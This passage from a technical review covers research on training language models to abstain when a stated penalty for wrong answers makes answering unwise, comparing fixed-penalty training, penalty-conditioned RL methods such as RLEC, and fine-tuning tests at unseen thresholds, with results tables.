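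The consistency across all four recipes is also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 used essentially the same preference data. That leaves two sources, with average increases of 0.097 for the shared data and 0.078 for OLMo 3's own. A developer could test the explanation directly by training the same supervised checkpoint on several sets of preference data and measuring the response curve after each.

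## Training models under varying penalties

Besides stating the penalty in the prompt, developers can build it into reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a higher reward more likely. The usual reward is the same for an abstention as for a wrong answer. A three-way reward uses the points of the penalty scale, 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, so the rule for when to answer stays the same.

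A developer can use this reward in two ways. One is to train a separate model for each value of L, so that users can pick the model that suits their stakes. The other is penalty-conditioned training, in which a single model is trained on prompts that state different penalties for different questions, and the reward changes to match. A single model must use the number in its prompt to produce a rising response curve, whereas separate models can produce one without using the number, because each was trained under a different penalty.

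### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues found that prompts alone barely changed abstention, so they turned to training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, applies the three-way reward with a fixed penalty. They first tried it on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each of five to seven islanders always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 puzzles, giving each copy a different penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20), and tested them on another 10,000.

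With no penalty, the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its errors fell below 2%. The model trained at a penalty of 10 declined roughly a third of all puzzles, including more than 95% of the hard ones, and more than 99% of its answers were right. At a penalty of 20, the model declined everything. (A caption in the paper's appendix puts the error rate of the strictest models at 10% to 15%. This contradicts the main results and looks like a mistake.)

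The researchers then trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 2,538 other problems. They also used these problems to choose which version of each model to keep, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

| Training penalty | Confidence threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy of answers |
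|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

The accuracy of the answers exceeds the threshold at every penalty, but this is an easy test because the model trained without a penalty already got 89% right. A harder test is the earlier prediction that, if made to answer the problems it stops answering when the penalty rises from 5 to 10, the model should get 83% to 91% of them right.

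Mohamadi and colleagues recorded which problems each model usually declined, and how often the model trained without a penalty got those problems right. The model trained with a penalty of 5 usually declined 321 problems, and the unpenalised model got 54.8% of them right. With a penalty of 10, the model usually declined 878 problems, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of them right. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the unpenalised model got about 87% of the 557 extra problems right, which is inside the range.

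The next table repeats this calculation for the other steps. It also covers a third experiment, in which the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested it on both MedMCQA and MedQA.

| Test | Rise in penalty | Rise in threshold | Extra questions declined | Share the unpenalised model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 46 | 68% |
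| MATH | 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 121 | 77% |
| MATH | 5 to 10 | 83% to 91% | 557 | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 1,428 | 52% |
| MedMCQA | 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 510 | 75% |
| MedQA | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 693 | 49% |
| MedQA | 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 244 | 74% |

Five of the seven figures fall inside the range the answering rule prescribes, and the other two miss it by about a point. This is fairly strong evidence that training put the cut-offs in about the right places, and the trained models follow the rule much more closely than the prompted models did. The comparison with the rule assumes that a stricter model declines every question a more lenient one declines, which won't be exactly true of separately trained models.

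These results don't show that a model adjusts its abstention to the stated penalty. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 point to 5 lowered the medical model's abstention rate on MedMCQA slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have risen.

### A single model for every penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

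A model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as if every wrong answer lost 3.6 points, the average penalty. It can therefore do fairly well by learning to answer only when its confidence is above a single cut-off of 3.6/4.6, or 78%. Adjusting the cut-off to the stated penalty would earn a higher reward but is more complicated to learn. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models learn the single cut-off first and improve little with further training.

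Jiayun Wu and colleagues (not the Wu team that varied the points in multiple-choice prompts) had less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, draws a random confidence threshold for each question, writes it into the prompt and sets the error penalty to match. The model's error rate stayed about the same whatever the stated threshold. They attributed this to noise, because the model had trouble learning a consistent strategy when thresholds were drawn from the whole range.

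He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure with another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The model's abstention rates at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% stayed almost identical during training. But the researchers offer a more specific explanation, that the training algorithm removes most of the information about the threshold before the model can learn from it.

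### How training loses the threshold

Explicit Risk Thresholding uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, eight in He and colleagues' experiments. The algorithm then gives each reply an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)/(standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

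Suppose six of the eight replies are correct and two are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so each wrong reply has an advantage of −1.5/0.87 = −1.73. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. Each wrong reply still has an advantage of −7.5/4.33 = −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the heavier penalty.

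The same thing happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. If four replies are wrong and four abstain, for example, training favours abstaining equally strongly at both thresholds. If all eight replies have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A group with all three outcomes keeps some of the information. With four correct replies, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is 0.25 at a threshold of 50%. Abstaining earns 0, which is below average, so training discourages it. At 90%, the average is −1.75, so training encourages abstaining. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't fix the problem.

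Their own method, RLEC, makes three changes. The first is to drop the division, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. In the example with six correct replies and two wrong ones, a wrong reply now has an advantage of −1.5 at a threshold of 50% and −7.5 at 90%.

This creates a new problem because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so questions with strict thresholds start to dominate the updates. The second change therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the threshold and b controls how much the rewards shrink. The rewards are unchanged when b = 0, while at b = 1 a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the penalty never exceeds 1. This rescaling doesn't change the answering rule.

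However, what the model learned depended on b. With b fixed at 0, it began to distinguish the thresholds fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish them. The reward still favoured the right decision at every threshold, but the incentive was apparently too weak to learn from. The third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal at first and more stable updates later.

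He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them maths problems and half questions about supplied passages from HotpotQA. The prompt set the threshold at 0 in a tenth of cases and at a random value up to 90% in the rest. Averaged over eight tests, the share of questions the model answered fell from about 81% at a threshold of 10% to about 51% at 90%, while the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. With Explicit Risk Thresholding and a fixed-penalty method, results on the same tests barely changed with the threshold.

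Coverage changed by 30 points, so the model responded to the number in the prompt, but at the strictest threshold its answers were still about 9 points less accurate on average than the prompt required. The training also reduced the model's ability only slightly. When it had to answer, it got 57.4% of the pooled test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is hard to know how much the results would change with another run.

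Their diagnosis can't explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded weakly, because that model was trained with Dr. GRPO, which already leaves out the division. The model may have needed more training. It had 150 updates, while He and colleagues' models had nearly 600, and with b fixed at 0.5 the thresholds separated clearly only after about 400.

### When training ends in refusal

A heavy penalty can also teach a model to decline every question. The puzzle model trained without a penalty got about 84% of its answers right. At a penalty of 20, a model with that accuracy would lose an average of 0.16 × 20 − 0.84 = 2.36 points per answer. Until the model learns which of its answers are likely to be right, it can raise its reward just by answering less often.

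A model that abstains on almost every question may stop learning. When all eight replies to a question are abstentions, all the rewards and advantages are 0, with or without division by the standard deviation. If the model answers a question 1% of the time, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing an answer. At 0.1%, the chance is less than 1%. The model would then almost never give the correct answer that would teach it to try again, even on a puzzle it could easily solve.

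Among Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models, the one trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but only about 10% by the end. The model trained with a penalty of 20 collapsed into declining every puzzle and never recovered. This was far from its best option, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20.

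Near-total abstention can be a sensible response to a high penalty rather than a training failure, though. On MedMCQA, the model trained at a penalty of 10 declined 99.6% of the questions. The model trained at a penalty of 5 answered 7% of them with 87% accuracy. Under a penalty of 10, those answers would have lost an average of 0.43 points each, so there was little to gain from answering.

Moon cites Che and colleagues (2026) for the point that reinforcement learning can collapse to constant abstention when a model is free to abstain. Their title, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, names two things that can fail. The reward gradient is presumably the learning signal that disappears when every reply abstains. The KL anchor is an extra term that discourages a model from drifting away from its starting version, and one might have hoped it would pull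 the model back towards answering. Mohamadi and colleagues switched this term off in their puzzle experiments, so the collapse at a penalty of 20 doesn't show whether it helps.

Mixing penalties during training might reduce the risk that a model collapses into always abstaining. At a threshold of 0, there is always a reason to answer. He et al. included questions with this threshold throughout training, which may have kept their model answering, although they didn't test this.

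### Thresholds missing from training

A model could learn a separate behavior for each threshold used in training without learning what the number means. Testing it at other thresholds helps show whether it has learned the meaning. Moon ran this test on the released OLMo 3 7B model after training it with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

Moon first estimated the chance that each of the model's answers to 2,276 TriviaQA questions was right. Moon then trained the model to imitate example replies, which were its own answer if this estimate exceeded the threshold stated in the prompt and "I don't know" otherwise. In the first version, some prompts stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, some gave no rule, and some told the model never to abstain.

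After this training, the model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 50% and none at 90%. At the unseen thresholds of 60% and 75%, it answered 4% and 1%, correctly answering less often as the threshold rose. But at an unseen threshold of 30%, where it should have answered the most, it answered only 17%. Item-level reversals occurred on 14.6% of the questions.

A second version trained the model at thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which it had not seen in training. Reversals fell to 0.1% of questions. At each unseen threshold, the share of questions answered lay between the shares at the neighbouring thresholds. At the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, the model scored 0.08 and 0.05 points per question on the penalty scale, clearly above the always-abstain baseline. At 75%, it only matched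 that baseline.

This version still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. The test compared the model's decisions with an external rule that answered whenever the estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. At an unseen threshold, the model should have agreed most with the rule for that threshold, but it never agreed with that rule more than with the rule for a neighbouring trained threshold. One reason is that the model was too cautious, answering 27% of the questions at the 50% threshold while the rule answered 36%. Its curve therefore had the right shape but was shifted towards abstaining. This was also a single run with 50% more training examples than the first version, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

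Moon had better results with Qwen2.5-7B, even though its training prompts stated only the original two thresholds. At the unseen threshold of 75%, training raised its score from −0.054 to +0.088, well above the baseline. This result comes from one run and 500 questions. The training data may explain part of the difference between the models. At the 90% threshold, the target reply was an answer for 29% of Qwen's questions but only 3.3% of OLMo's, so OLMo had almost no examples of answering under a strict threshold.

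He and colleagues trained with thresholds at every whole percentage up to 90%, which avoided large gaps. Most of their tests therefore provide little evidence about unseen thresholds, but they also tested values from 91% to 95% on AIME, a maths competition for school students. Abstention kept rising, with small fluctuations and no abrupt change. The step from 90% to 95% is short, but the matching penalty more than doubles, from 9 points to 19. The result also rests on only 60 problems, from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The researchers collected 1,024 replies at each threshold, which reduces the noise in the replies but doesn't broaden the set of problems.

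Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and held back 65% and 85% for testing. They compared four training schemes, running each three times. In one scheme, the prompt stated different thresholds but the reward always used 75%. Comparing this scheme with one whose reward matched the stated threshold shows whether varying the reward helps.

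None of the differences between the four schemes was consistent enough to establish a benefit. This is only weak evidence that such training can't work, because each run used just 12,096 replies, about 1% as many as He and colleagues used. The runs also used the b = 1 reward, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. He and colleagues' model never learned to distinguish thresholds with that reward.

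### New wordings and new questions

Moon's OLMo models learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt, and adding one line undid this, even though the line didn't change the penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 75%, the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 1% to between 93% and 94% in the version trained on two thresholds, and to 93% in the version trained on four. Before this training, OLMo 3 had answered only about 53% of the labelled training questions correctly, so it should not have answered nearly every question at a 75% threshold.

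Moon also restated the threshold as points, telling the version trained on two thresholds that a wrong answer would lose 1, 3 or 4 points (equivalent to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%). The model answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it didn't answer fewer as the penalty grew. It had learned to respond to a percentage in a familiar sentence, and this didn't carry over to the same choice in different words.

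He and colleagues used the same prompt for training and testing, so their smooth curves don't show whether RLEC is less sensitive to wording. They trained their model on many more thresholds, which might help, but they used the same wording for each one.

The tests covered a wide range of questions. The table gives results for a larger, 30-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Scores are averaged over ten values of the threshold t, from 0 to 90%. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining every question scores 0. "Ordinary training" rewards only correct answers.

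| Test | Accuracy when made to answer | Score, ordinary training | Score, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| MATH-500 | 78.6% | 0.329 | 0.353 |
| MMLU-Pro, science subjects | 76.7% | 0.300 | 0.336 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| GPQA | 47.1% | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | −0.309 | −0.132 |

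RLEC matched or improved the score on every test, including science questions unlike those in its training data. The two scores that stayed negative were on tests of factual recall. He and colleagues point out that when a model lacks the knowledge for most questions, it has few correct answers to pick out. That explains why the scores can't be high, but not why they are below 0, since a model can decline questions when it detects that it lacks the knowledge.

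The model did well on AIME even though it got only 27% of the problems right, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative scores either. A more likely reason is that the training questions gave it much more practice at judging its own maths than at judging its memory for isolated facts.

Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models, each trained at a single penalty, transferred better. Their training questions, from MedMCQA, had a median length of about ten words, while MedQA questions describe whole clinical cases in more than a hundred. The models trained at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 were right on 57%, 73% and 86% of the MedQA questions they answered, above their thresholds of 50%, 67% and 83%. Still, both tests are multiple-choice medical exams, and a model trained at a fixed penalty doesn't have to interpret a number.

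A separate selector that decides which answers to give can also fail on new questions. Terven and colleagues also trained such a selector, without changing the answering model, to withhold any answer whose estimated chance of being right fell below the threshold. Over the two held-out thresholds on TriviaQA, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with filtering by the original model's own adjusted confidence. On NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, the selector beat the same filter but scored below the always-abstain baseline. Because the selector simply compares its estimates with the threshold, its losses on NQ-Open must come from estimates that were too high for the new questions.
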